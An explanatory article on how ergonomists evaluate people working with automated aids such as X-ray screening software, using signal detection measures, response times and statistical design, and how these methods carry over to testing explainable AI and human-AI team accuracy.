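# Evaluating people working with automation, and how the method was extended to explainable AI

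## What it means to evaluate a person working with automation

Ergonomics, also known as human factors, is the study of how people work with machines and with the other parts of a system. Ergonomists use that knowledge to design and test systems. The International Ergonomics Association adopted an official definition in August 2000 that lists human well-being and overall system performance as the discipline's two aims. The full definition is in *What is ergonomics?*, a page from the Federation of European Ergonomics Societies (FEES).

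Automation is the use of a machine to do, on its own, a job that a person used to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives much the same definition in its 2003 human factors design standard. Few automated systems run with nobody around them. When a person must act on, approve or correct the system's output, engineers say there is a human in the loop. An automated system that gives this person information, a recommendation or a decision is called an aid.

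At an airport checkpoint, a screener looks at X-ray images of bags while detection software draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. In a cockpit, a pilot watches the engine gauges while flying, and a monitoring aid announces when a reading leaves its safe range. In a hospital, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked possible tumours. In each case, the software helps with the search, but the person makes the decision. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* notes that the screening officer makes the final decision about a bag, so anyone evaluating new X-ray equipment has to take the officer into account too.

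### Why a test of the machine is not enough

A developer can measure an aid's accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly, by running it over stored images without any users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a standalone performance assessment. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), which advises makers of software that marks up scans, treats testing with clinicians separately. Its companion document, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), gives reasons for testing with clinicians. Their performance may depend on whether they see the marks during their first reading or after it, and on the marks' size, shape and number. Most of this guidance is advice, but for one class of device, medical image analysers, it restates a binding rule that the maker must show the device improves the performance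 of the people reading the images.

An accurate aid can fail that test because people don't use it. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 15 certified screeners an aid they could turn on or off, and three worked without it for the whole experiment. Checking an aid also takes effort. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the system perform worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. People can also follow an aid when it is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a tendency to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

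A model's accuracy alone does not show how well a person will perform with it, because the result also depends on when the person defers to it. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of security inspectors with those of a contraband-detection model on 33,819 images. An expert's second look supplied the correct answers, so the figures depend on that expert's accuracy. Inspectors and model were both right on 26,943 images and both wrong on 479. Only the inspectors were right on 4,812 images, and only the model was right on 1,585. The model was therefore 84.4 percent accurate and the inspectors 93.9 percent. If the inspectors saw the model's output before deciding and always deferred to it, the pair would score 84.4 percent, well below the inspectors alone. If they sided with the model only when it was right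 and they were wrong, the pair would score 98.6 percent with the same model.

### The standard experiment

So ergonomists test the person and the automation together. The experimenter picks the main task the system is meant to support and reduces it to a question with a right answer, such as whether a bag contains a gun or a knife. The experimenter then prepares a large set of items, or trials. Each item is one case that the participant sees and the experimenter scores, in this example a single X-ray image.

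The experimenter must know the right answer to every item, but nobody knows it for certain with ordinary luggage, so researchers make their own items. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) had two experts merge pictures of bombs, guns and knives into 144 of 600 X-ray images of harmless bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar practice on live equipment at airports. The system projects pre-recorded threats onto images of real baggage, which gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide and lets the airport record how well the screeners perform.

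Using built items makes a test less realistic. About a quarter of the images in Huegli and colleagues' experiment contained a threat, because a test with very few threats yields too little data. At a real checkpoint the share is around 2 to 4 percent, even with the projected threats included, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare.

Participants then do the task under different conditions, or versions of the working arrangement. The experimenter compares these with a baseline condition, which in the simplest case is the same task without the aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues randomly assigned certified screeners, and students who had never screened a bag, to work with or without the aid. Each person judged 265 images, half of them containing a gun or a knife. The aid raised an alarm whenever there was a target, but it also raised alarms on harmless bags and sometimes marked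 the wrong object. Students with the aid correctly located 56.7 percent of the targets, compared with 42.0 percent for students without it. Screeners located 77.8 percent with the aid and 74.1 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The pattern was similar for d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say "yes".

With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit to the screeners. Still, an airport that had tested this aid only on students would have greatly overestimated how much it would help screeners. The FAA's standard requires designers to test a system with representative users, in a realistic operational environment, before it goes into service.

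Chavaillaz and colleagues made a between-person comparison, in which different people worked in different conditions. Differences in skill between people can distort such a comparison. Without any aid, the screeners located 32 percentage points more of the targets than the students did, over twice what the aid added for the students. If a few unusually sharp-eyed students had been assigned to the aided group, their skill would have looked like an effect of the aid. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely. Everyone also took a pre-test without the aid, and the scores of the people about to receive it did not differ from the others' by more than chance would explain.

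In a within-person comparison, the same people work in every condition. Each person is compared with themselves, which removes the effect of differences in ability between people. But people improve with practice, get tired, or remember images they have already seen, and habits they form with the aid may persist after it is removed. Experimenters vary the order of the conditions to spread these effects evenly, but this does not eliminate them.

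Many experiments combine the two designs. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, every screener looked for guns, knives and bombs, so the three kinds of threat can be compared within each person. But each screener used only one of three versions of an explosives-detection aid. In one version, all the wrong alarms fell on bags with no threat in them. In the other two, some or all of the wrong alarms drew attention to a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or a knife elsewhere. Screeners who used these two versions missed more knives, by roughly 8 percent. Because every screener had an aid, the baseline was another version of the aid rather than unaided work.

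The experimenter measures speed as well as accuracy, usually as response time, the time from the item's appearance to the participant's answer. People can slow down to catch more or hurry and catch less, so neither score means much alone. Response times in Huegli and colleagues' experiment hardly differed between the versions of the aid, so haste probably doesn't explain the extra knives the screeners missed.

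An average over all the items can also hide what happens when the aid fails. The FAA's standard requires tests in both normal and failure modes. *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka that illustrates why both are needed. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, reported passing points on a map and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid knew that it could err and that the gauges and the map were always right.

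| Events | Mean correct, with the aid | Mean correct, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka reports the totals and most of the parts, and the "about 6" follows by subtraction. (Skitka's discussion puts aided accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but a mean of 2.44 misses in six gives 59 percent.) The aid helped overall because it added about an eighth of a correct answer per event when it worked and subtracted about half of one when it failed. At those rates, the benefit would vanish if the aid failed on about one event in five, instead of the 12 in 100 that Skitka chose. This is only a rough figure, because people would probably grow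 warier of an aid that failed so often. The overall result of any such experiment depends on the mix of items, so a reader needs to know the mix.

### Where the method came from

The method dates back to the Second World War, when sound aircraft with well-trained pilots kept crashing. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a US Army lieutenant, showed that replacing confusing controls with ones pilots could tell apart eliminated much "pilot error". Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. His research, published in 1950, is the source for Bainbridge's statement that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. By around 1980 researchers were applying the same kind of experiment to automated cockpits and industrial control rooms, where machines had taken over much of the control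 and operators were left to watch.

Bainbridge's five-page paper, the classic warning from those years, draws on other people's studies, mostly of process plants, rather than a new experiment. It argues that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who think the operator unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. In manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an emergency allows no such time. Keeping a log does not prevent inattention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most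 successful automated systems, in which the operator rarely has to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Not all of this applies to other work. A screener who judges one bag after another gets plenty of practice at looking, and the half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's point about checking the machine applies more broadly. Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it decides well. Bainbridge concluded that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the operators can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less technically efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its steps to find the point of disagreement.

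### From the aid to its explanation

Explainable AI (XAI), a later answer to the same difficulty, covers both AI systems built to give users reasons for their outputs and the research on such systems. A reason might be a highlighted patch of an image or a sentence naming the facts that most influenced the output. Researchers in this field borrowed the ergonomic experiment, including those in the programme run from 2017 to 2021 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), accuracy is the most common measure of performance in studies where users classify things, and researchers often compare the person and the AI together with either one alone. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that much of the earlier writing on evaluation dealt with the software or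 its interface and overlooked how well person and machine performed at work.

An explanation is harder to test than an aid. An experimenter can compare an aid's answers with the known ones without involving a user. An explanation gives no answer to the task, and it affects performance only through the person who reads it. Testing an explanation also requires a different baseline. If people with an explained aid outperform people with no aid, the recommendation alone may account for the whole difference, so the fair comparison is with people who use the same aid without the explanation. Explanations can also help users understand an aid better, or merely make them like or trust it more, without changing their accuracy, so a task score may miss these effects.

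*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) holds that nobody can neatly separate an explainable system's performance from its user's. It also hypothesizes that explanations that satisfy the user will improve the user's performance. How must the ergonomic experiment change when it tests an explanation instead of the aid itself? Is a good explanation simply one that raises the user's score?

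## Accuracy and speed over many items

An experimenter has to choose how to score users before testing whether an explanation raises their scores. Accuracy, the obvious choice, has two limitations. People with the same accuracy can make quite different mistakes, and one person's accuracy can rise or fall with the mix of items while their skill stays the same.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an inspector looks at 200 images of machine parts, half of which show a defect, and answers "yes" (defect) or "no" to each. The inspector has no aid. A "yes" to a defective part is a hit, and a "no" is a miss. A "yes" to a sound part is a false alarm, and a "no" is a correct rejection. Two inspectors take the test:

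| Outcome | Part | Answer | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Defective | Yes | 70 | 85 |
| Miss | Defective | No | 30 | 15 |
| False alarm | Sound | Yes | 30 | 45 |
| Correct rejection | Sound | No | 70 | 55 |

Each inspector got 140 images right, so both are 70 percent accurate, but the second let through half as many defective parts as the first and rejected 15 more sound ones. The second is probably the better hire if the parts go into aircraft engines, though the first may be better if every false alarm stops the production line.

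The second inspector may see defects better, or may just say "yes" more often. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these possibilities. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains the basic idea. Each image gives the inspector an impression of how suspicious the part looks. Defective parts tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the impressions overlap, because an odd shadow on a sound part can look worse than a faint crack. The inspector says "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than some cutoff, called the criterion.

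Two numbers describe this inspector. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the average impression from defective parts and the average impression from sound ones. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cutoff:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate (hits divided by all defective parts) and F is the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by all sound parts). The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

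The formulas come from assuming that both kinds of impression follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If zero is halfway between the two averages, defective parts average d′/2, sound parts average −d′/2, and the cutoff is at c. The defective average is d′/2 − c above the cutoff, so z(H) = d′/2 − c. Likewise, z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

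For the first inspector, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.30) = −0.524, so d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. For the second, z(0.85) = 1.036 and z(0.45) = −0.126, so d′ is 1.16 and c is −0.46. A d′ of 0 means guessing. A negative c means a lean towards "yes", and a positive c means a lean towards "no". The second inspector's lean slightly lowers accuracy on this test. With a neutral cutoff and the same d′, that inspector would get about 72 percent right.

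The formulas fail when somebody makes no mistakes of one kind, because z(1) is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery and perception, therefore adds half a count to the empty cell. An inspector who finds all of 100 defects then has 100 hits and half a miss, which gives z(H) = 2.58. With only 20 defects in the test, a perfect record gives 1.97. The correction makes d′ depend on the length of the test, so comparing near-perfect scores from tests of different lengths is risky.

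The formulas also assume that impressions of sound and defective parts form equally wide bell curves. Impressions of defective parts may well vary more, because defects range from hairline cracks to holes. If so, the calculated d′ changes when the inspector moves the cutoff, and it does not fully separate ability from bias.

### How many images, and how many people

Each inspector's score would be slightly different on another 200 images. If a person's true accuracy is p, the standard error of their score over n items is √(p(1−p)/n). At 70 percent accuracy over 200 items, it is 3.2 percentage points. About 95 percent of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin is roughly ±6 points. Over 20 items, it is ±20 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, and a margin of ±2 points would take about 2,000.

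The same reasoning applies to d′ and c. Each inspector's d′ has a standard error of about 0.19, so the difference of 0.11 between them could easily be luck, and the test has not shown that either inspector sees better. The difference of 0.46 in c is more than three times its standard error, which shows that the second inspector says "yes" more readily.

Testing more people adds another source of error. Thirty inspectors who judge 200 images each produce 6,000 answers, and putting 6,000 into the formula gives a margin of about ±1 point. That margin is much too narrow for inspectors in general, because some people are better than others and each person's answers all depend on the same person's skill. If true accuracy varies between inspectors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin is about ±3. Recruiting more inspectors would narrow it, but showing each one more images would make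 little difference.

Studies have to sample images as well as people. Suppose everyone judges the same 20 images, and the share of people who get an image right varies across images with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average for those 20 images then estimates the average for images in general to within about ±9 points, whether 30 or 3,000 people take the test. Comparing two conditions on the same images reduces this uncertainty, since a hard image is hard in both, but eliminates it only if the aid helps equally on every image.

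Drawing a different set of items for each person spreads this risk, but it also makes the AI more accurate for some people than for others. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 participants each judged 20 cases drawn at random from a pool of 46, with equal numbers of the two correct answers. If the AI had been right on three quarters of the pool, its accuracy would have been between 60 and 90 percent for most participants. Some would seem skilled, or seem well served by their explanations, only because they drew more of the cases the AI got right.

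A person's answers are also linked over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using an aid. They define an immediate effect, the change when someone first gets the aid, and a habituation effect, the further change from having had it all along. The two add up to the overall effect. An aid might add 8 points at first and lose 5 of them as users stop checking it, leaving 3. Another might add 1 point at first and 2 more as users learn its weaknesses. Both have the same overall effect, but the benefit of the first shrinks with use while the benefit of the second grows. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never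 had it.

This is a problem for a common design, in which the experimenter switches the aid on for a random half of each person's items. The unaided items are no longer a clean baseline, because the person carries over habits from the aided ones. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the aid throughout, giving others no aid, and starting or stopping it at staggered times for the rest. Their design removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. An experimenter who cares only about the overall effect may do better by assigning each person to one condition.

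### When targets are rare

On real production lines, far fewer than half the parts are defective. Suppose the rate is 2 percent, so that 1,000 images contain 20 defects. If the two inspectors keep the hit and false-alarm rates they had in the test, the first stays at 70 percent accuracy but the second drops to 56 percent. The table also shows results for the first inspector if they became much more reluctant to say "yes" (c = 1) with no change in d′, and for someone who passes every part without looking.

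| Who judges | Defects found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector | 14 | 294 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Second inspector | 17 | 441 | 56% | 3.7% |
| First inspector, more reluctant | about 6 | about 62 | 92% | 9% |
| Someone who passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98% | none given |

Ranking these four people by accuracy nearly reverses the order that anyone who wants to find defects would choose, putting the person who finds none first and the inspector who finds the most last. When targets are rare, nearly all the items are harmless, so accuracy mostly reflects how seldom a person raises a false alarm. Even a good hit rate does not make a "yes" trustworthy. Of every 100 parts the first inspector rejects, more than 95 are sound.

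*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) cites work by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people grew readier to say "yes", and raised more false alarms, as targets became more common. A response bias measured with defects in half the images therefore probably won't carry over to a factory where defects are rare. But testing at the real rate takes many images. If 2 percent of images contain defects, a 200-image test has four, so the measured hit rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Collecting 100 defects takes 5,000 images. Experimenters who use a larger share of defects should report hit and false-alarm rates separately, so that readers can recalculate accuracy for the defect rate they expect at work.

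### Response time and throughput

A few very slow answers can distort an average response time. If someone takes 6 seconds on each of ten images and then a minute on the next, the mean is 10.9 seconds, but the median is still 6. For this reason, researchers often report medians or drop extreme times using a rule they state.

Timing people is also better than asking them how long they took. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. The evidence included hidden timings of 1,001 participants who did tasks with or without a chatbot. Even when users like a system, their ratings can differ from measured times. In *SimXAI* (2026), 30 lay users tried two conversational systems that answered questions about an AI model. With the better system, they got 92.1 percent of test questions right, compared with 59.0 percent with the other, and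 chatted for 5.8 minutes rather than 7.4. Yet they rated its response time slightly lower, at 4.03 out of 5 against 4.37, perhaps because each reply took longer to arrive.

Throughput is the number of items a person completes in a given time. Multiplying it by accuracy gives the number of correct answers in that time. An inspector who gets 78 percent right at 6 seconds an image judges 10 images a minute and gets 7.8 of them right. If the inspector's aid comes with an explanation that takes 3 seconds to read and changes none of the answers, the inspector takes 9 seconds an image and gets 5.2 right per minute.

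Even perfect accuracy would yield only 6.7 correct answers a minute at that pace, so no explanation that takes 3 seconds to read could improve the rate here. The rate is a reasonable measure if errors do little harm and images are plentiful, but a poor one for the inspection of engine parts. If the explanation raised accuracy from 78 to 85 percent, it would prevent 14 errors in 200 images and take ten extra minutes, or about 43 seconds per error prevented, which many employers would gladly accept.

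Extra reading time of this size is realistic. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested guidance meant to stop people from reading more into an AI's explanation than it supports. Participants averaged 10.1 minutes with the plain explanation, 15.7 minutes with one form of added guidance, and 16.2 minutes with another.

Speed can also mean how fast people learn. Trials to criterion is the number of items a person works through before reaching a preset standard, such as 18 right answers in a block of 20. (This "criterion" is unrelated to the cutoff in signal detection theory.) If novices reach the standard after 80 images with an explained aid and after 140 with a plain one, the explanation has shortened their training, even if both groups end up equally accurate. People can meet a lenient standard by luck. Someone stuck at a true accuracy of 70 percent has about a 3.5 percent chance of getting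 at least 18 right in any one block, but about a 30 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten blocks. Requiring two such blocks in a row cuts the ten-block chance to about 1 percent.

### The speed–accuracy trade-off

The speed–accuracy trade-off (people can hurry and make more errors, or slow down and make fewer) makes many comparisons ambiguous. If people get 74 percent right in 5 seconds with one aid and 78 percent right in 7 seconds with another, the second aid may be better, or it may just have made them more careful. The comparison is straightforward only when one aid is better on both speed and accuracy, or better on one and equal on the other. Pay can also affect how people make the trade-off. Participants who earn a flat fee for finishing an online study earn more per hour by hurrying, while a professional inspector may have good reason not to hurry.

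*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found a weak correlation of 0.325 between users' total time and their accuracy, so time accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in accuracy. This correlation does not show whether the same user would be more accurate if they slowed down, because slow users may differ from fast ones in ability or motivation.

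A more direct solution is to control how long people look. The experimenter shows items for several fixed durations and plots accuracy against viewing time. The resulting curve is a time–accuracy function. Liechty used this method to study aids for luggage screening, and described each person's curve with the equation

d′(t) = A[1 − e^(−(t − I)/R)] for t greater than I, and d′(t) = 0 before that.

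Here t is the viewing time, and I is the time at which performance first rises above guessing. R sets how quickly performance climbs from there (a smaller R means a faster climb), and A is the asymptote, the level at which it flattens out. Liechty calls I + R the processing time, at which d′ has reached 63 percent of its asymptote.

An invented example shows why the whole curve matters. Suppose that without an aid, the asymptote A is 2.4, I is 0.2 seconds and R is 0.8 seconds, so that d′ after one second is 1.52. One aid raises A to 3.0 without changing I or R. Another only reduces R to 0.51 seconds, so that d′ approaches the same asymptote faster. After one second, d′ is 1.90 with either aid, and an experimenter who tested only at that point would conclude that they were equally good. After three seconds, d′ is 2.9 with the first aid and 2.4 with the second, which is hardly better than the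 2.3 reached without an aid. The first aid is therefore better for a screener who can stop the belt, while the second suits one with a moving belt and a long queue.

Liechty ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of bags and decided whether to stop each bag or let it pass. Half the bags contained the knife. Each image appeared for 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 milliseconds, followed by a jumble of overlaid bags to prevent further inspection. Everyone judged 200 images in each of three conditions. In one, they had no aid. In another, a yellow circle marked the area most likely to hold a weapon. The circle appeared on every image, so its presence didn't indicate whether the bag contained a knife. In the third, a red or green frame around the whole image showed the aid's recommendation to stop the bag or let it pass. The aids were 90 percent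 reliable in the first experiment and 60 percent reliable in the second, and Liechty told participants how reliable their aids were.

With the 90 percent aids, d′ was higher than without an aid, and the circle and the frame did about equally well. A conventional analysis would have shown only this. In the curves, the average asymptote was 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the frame and 2.98 with the circle, while processing time hardly changed. The data were about six times more likely if the aids had no effect on processing time than if they had one. So the circle seems to have raised the level people could reach rather than the rate at which they took in the image. This is a little surprising, since narrowing the search area might be expected to speed people up. A higher asymptote can still save time. In the invented example, reaching a d′ of 2 takes 1.6 seconds without an aid and 1.1 seconds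 with the aid that raises only the asymptote.

The 60 percent aids brought no benefit. Sensitivity was about the same with and without them, and the curves did not clearly differ in asymptote or processing time.

These results are tentative. Overall, the evidence that the asymptote differed across the three conditions was weak, and only the comparison between the circle and no aid was reasonably clear. Liechty also had to drop 14 of the 60 participants because the equation did not fit their data, partly because several of them had done better at 250 milliseconds than at longer exposures. Sampling error probably explains much of that, since 200 images spread over five durations leave about 40 for each point on a person's curve, and a d′ from 40 images has a standard error of 0.4 or more. Estimating a time–accuracy function therefore takes many more items than estimating a single score.

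### Modelling how a choice builds up

When an experimenter can't control viewing time, or wants to know how long people choose to take, a model of the decision can help separate skill from caution. In an evidence-accumulation model, evidence for each possible answer builds up from the moment the item appears, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold. The rate of build-up, called the drift rate, reflects how efficiently the person extracts information. The threshold reflects caution, because a higher one means waiting for more evidence. The model has to reproduce the times of both right and wrong answers, so experimenters can use it to distinguish someone who is slow because they are careful from someone who finds the task hard.

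Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, fitted such a model, the linear ballistic accumulator, to the choices of 44 students. The students played the part of quality inspectors, selecting short bars and rejecting long ones. They worked without an aid, or with aids that were 95 or 80 percent accurate. With an aid, they either chose the bar themselves after seeing its recommendation or pressed a button to agree or disagree with it. The results for the easier bars were:

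| Condition | Median response time (ms) | Accuracy | Drift rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 639 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 739 |
| 95% aid, choose the bar | 669 | 91.4% | 0.79 | 803 |
| 80% aid, choose the bar | 657 | 85.3% | 0.71 | 755 |
| 95% aid, agree or disagree | 657 | 93.0% | 0.76 | 689 |
| 80% aid, agree or disagree | 811 | 82.7% | 0.66 | 799 |

When students chose the bar themselves, the better aid made them more accurate but no faster. According to the model, the aid did help them process the bars more quickly, but they used the gain to be more careful, so their times alone would not show it. A rough calculation supports this. Evidence in this model starts at 244 on average. Without an aid, it has to climb 495 units at 0.70 per millisecond, which takes 707 milliseconds. With the aid, it has to climb 559 units at 0.79 per millisecond, which takes 708. The higher threshold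 almost exactly cancels out the faster build-up.

According to the model, students giving agree-or-disagree answers were less cautious with the 95 percent aid and more cautious with the 80 percent aid. But response times with the better aid fell into two clusters, because some students agreed almost instantly whatever the aid recommended, while others took about as long as when they chose for themselves. Mahoney and Houpt fitted one set of values to all 44 students. The low threshold may therefore combine students who barely looked with students who looked as carefully as ever, and may describe neither group well. The median response time of 657 milliseconds has the same problem.

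### What studies of explanations measure

Researchers in explainable AI rarely go this far. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. About a fifth of them measured how well people performed with the AI's help, usually as the percentage of items they got right. One paper used completion time instead, and one on chess used the share of games won and the quality of players' moves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI, and lists accuracy as a measure in 16 studies and agreement with the AI in eight.

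*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* has the widest list of measures. Besides accuracy and time on the task, it includes false-positive and false-negative rates, recall and precision. Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, which was very low in the earlier case where defects were rare. The list leaves out d′ and c, but both can be calculated from the false-positive and false-negative rates. According to the survey, studies use different measures and often invent their own, which makes their results hard to combine. Reporting all four outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) would help a lot, because most other accuracy measures can be calculated from them.

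Researchers time people less often than they score them. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found that 23 of 82 user studies measured how well people did the task and only 12 measured how fast. Of those 12, eight actually timed the users. A few researchers separate the time people spend on the explanation from the time they spend on the rest of the task. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports two studies that did so with an eye tracker. Researchers can also fix the viewing time. In one *SketchXplain* (2026) experiment, participants identified facial expressions from different kinds of picture over 72 trials, and the researchers varied how long each picture appeared.

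Many of these studies are also too small to detect the differences they test for. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. Suppose 16 clinicians vary in skill as much as the inspectors above, and an experimenter gives explanations to only half of them. Even if each clinician judges 200 images, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about ±9 points, so a true improvement of 5 points would usually go undetected. Having all 16 work both with and without explanations would narrow the margin considerably, if the experimenter accounted for practice and carried-over habits.

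## How well the person and the aid do together

Suppose the first inspector, who gets 70 percent of the images right alone, now works with an aid that gets 80 percent right. As before, half the parts are defective, and the aid, like the inspector, errs equally often on defective and sound parts. Together they get 78 percent right. An experimenter can compare that score with the inspector's score alone, the aid's score alone, or the best score the two could reach by combining their evidence. The pair scores 8 points above the inspector, 2 below the aid and, as the next calculation shows, 4 to 6 below the best possible score.

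If the inspector and the aid together beat the inspector alone, that is a weak result here, because an inspector who copied every answer from the aid would gain 10 points and contribute nothing. The pair beats the aid alone only if the inspector corrects more of the aid's errors than they introduce. When the person is better than the aid, beating the person is the harder test. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when the pair beats the person alone, and "human–AI synergy" when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

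The weaker result still matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital that needs a radiologist to sign every report mainly wants to know whether the aid improves the radiologist's performance. But if a factory could run the aid by itself, keeping the inspector would cost money and lower accuracy by 2 points.

### The best a pair could do

If the inspector and the aid make their errors independently, at least one of them is right on 94 percent of the images. Nobody could reach 94 percent in practice, because that would require always knowing which of the two was right. A fairer standard is the best accuracy possible using only the evidence the inspector and the aid have.

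Let x be the inspector's impression of an image and y the aid's score for the same image, and let d₁ and d₂ be the d′ of the inspector and the aid. As before, x has a standard deviation of 1 and averages d₁/2 for defective parts and −d₁/2 for sound ones. The same holds for y, with d₂ in place of d₁. Suppose the aid reports the value of y, not just "yes" or "no".

The inspector can weigh an impression by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a defective part gives that impression as a sound part does. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio is e^(d₁x). The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the ratio for both impressions together is e^(d₁x + d₂y). When half the parts are defective, the best rule is to say "yes" whenever d₁x + d₂y is above zero.

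That sum behaves like a single, better impression. Its averages for defective and sound parts lie d₁² + d₂² apart, and its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives

d′ of the ideal pair = √(d₁² + d₂²)

The inspector's d′ is 1.05, and the aid's is 2 × z(0.80) = 1.68. The ideal pair therefore has a d′ of √(1.10 + 2.83) = 1.98 and, with a neutral cutoff, is right about 84 percent of the time.

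Many aids output only "yes" or "no". After a "yes" from this aid, the odds that the part is defective are 4 to 1. The inspector should agree unless their own impression favours "sound" by more than 4 to 1, which puts the cutoff at x = −ln 4/d₁ = −1.32. After a "no", the cutoff should move to +1.32.

Suppose the inspector uses this strategy on 100 images and the aid is right on 80 of them. When the aid correctly says "yes", the average impression is 0.52, which is 1.85 standard deviations above the cutoff, so the inspector agrees 97 percent of the time. When the aid wrongly says "no", the average impression is 0.80 standard deviations below the cutoff, so the inspector overrides it 21 percent of the time. By symmetry, the same rates apply when the aid correctly says "no" and when it wrongly says "yes". The pair therefore gets about 77.4 of the 80 images right where the aid is right, and 4.3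 of the 20 where it is wrong, for a total of about 82 percent. The inspector overrides the aid on about 7 images and is right on about 4 of them.

Both figures depend on the inspector and the aid making independent errors. If the same odd shadows mislead both, combining their judgments helps less. When their impressions of parts of the same kind have a correlation of r, the ideal d′ is √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)/(1 − r²)]. At r = 0.5 that is 1.70, or 80 percent, about the same as the aid alone. An experimenter who assumed independence would then blame the inspector for not achieving an impossible gain.

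### Why the most accurate aid may not make the best pair

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed workplaces such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises alarms and an operator checks them. Designers usually set the alarm threshold that gives the best hit and false-alarm rates for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods treated the monitor and the operator as two detectors with partly correlated errors, and found that this threshold does not give the best combined performance. Combined performance depends heavily on how well the threshold suits the way the operator monitors.

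An invented case shows how this can happen. An inspector who is 90 percent accurate looks only at the parts flagged by an aid that is 80 percent accurate. Out of 100 defective and 100 sound parts, the aid flags 80 defective ones and 20 sound ones. The inspector confirms the flag on 72 of the defective parts and 2 of the sound ones, so the pair gets 85 percent of all the parts right. The inspector would get 90 percent right by checking every part. The pair does worse because the inspector never sees the 20 defective parts that the aid passed.

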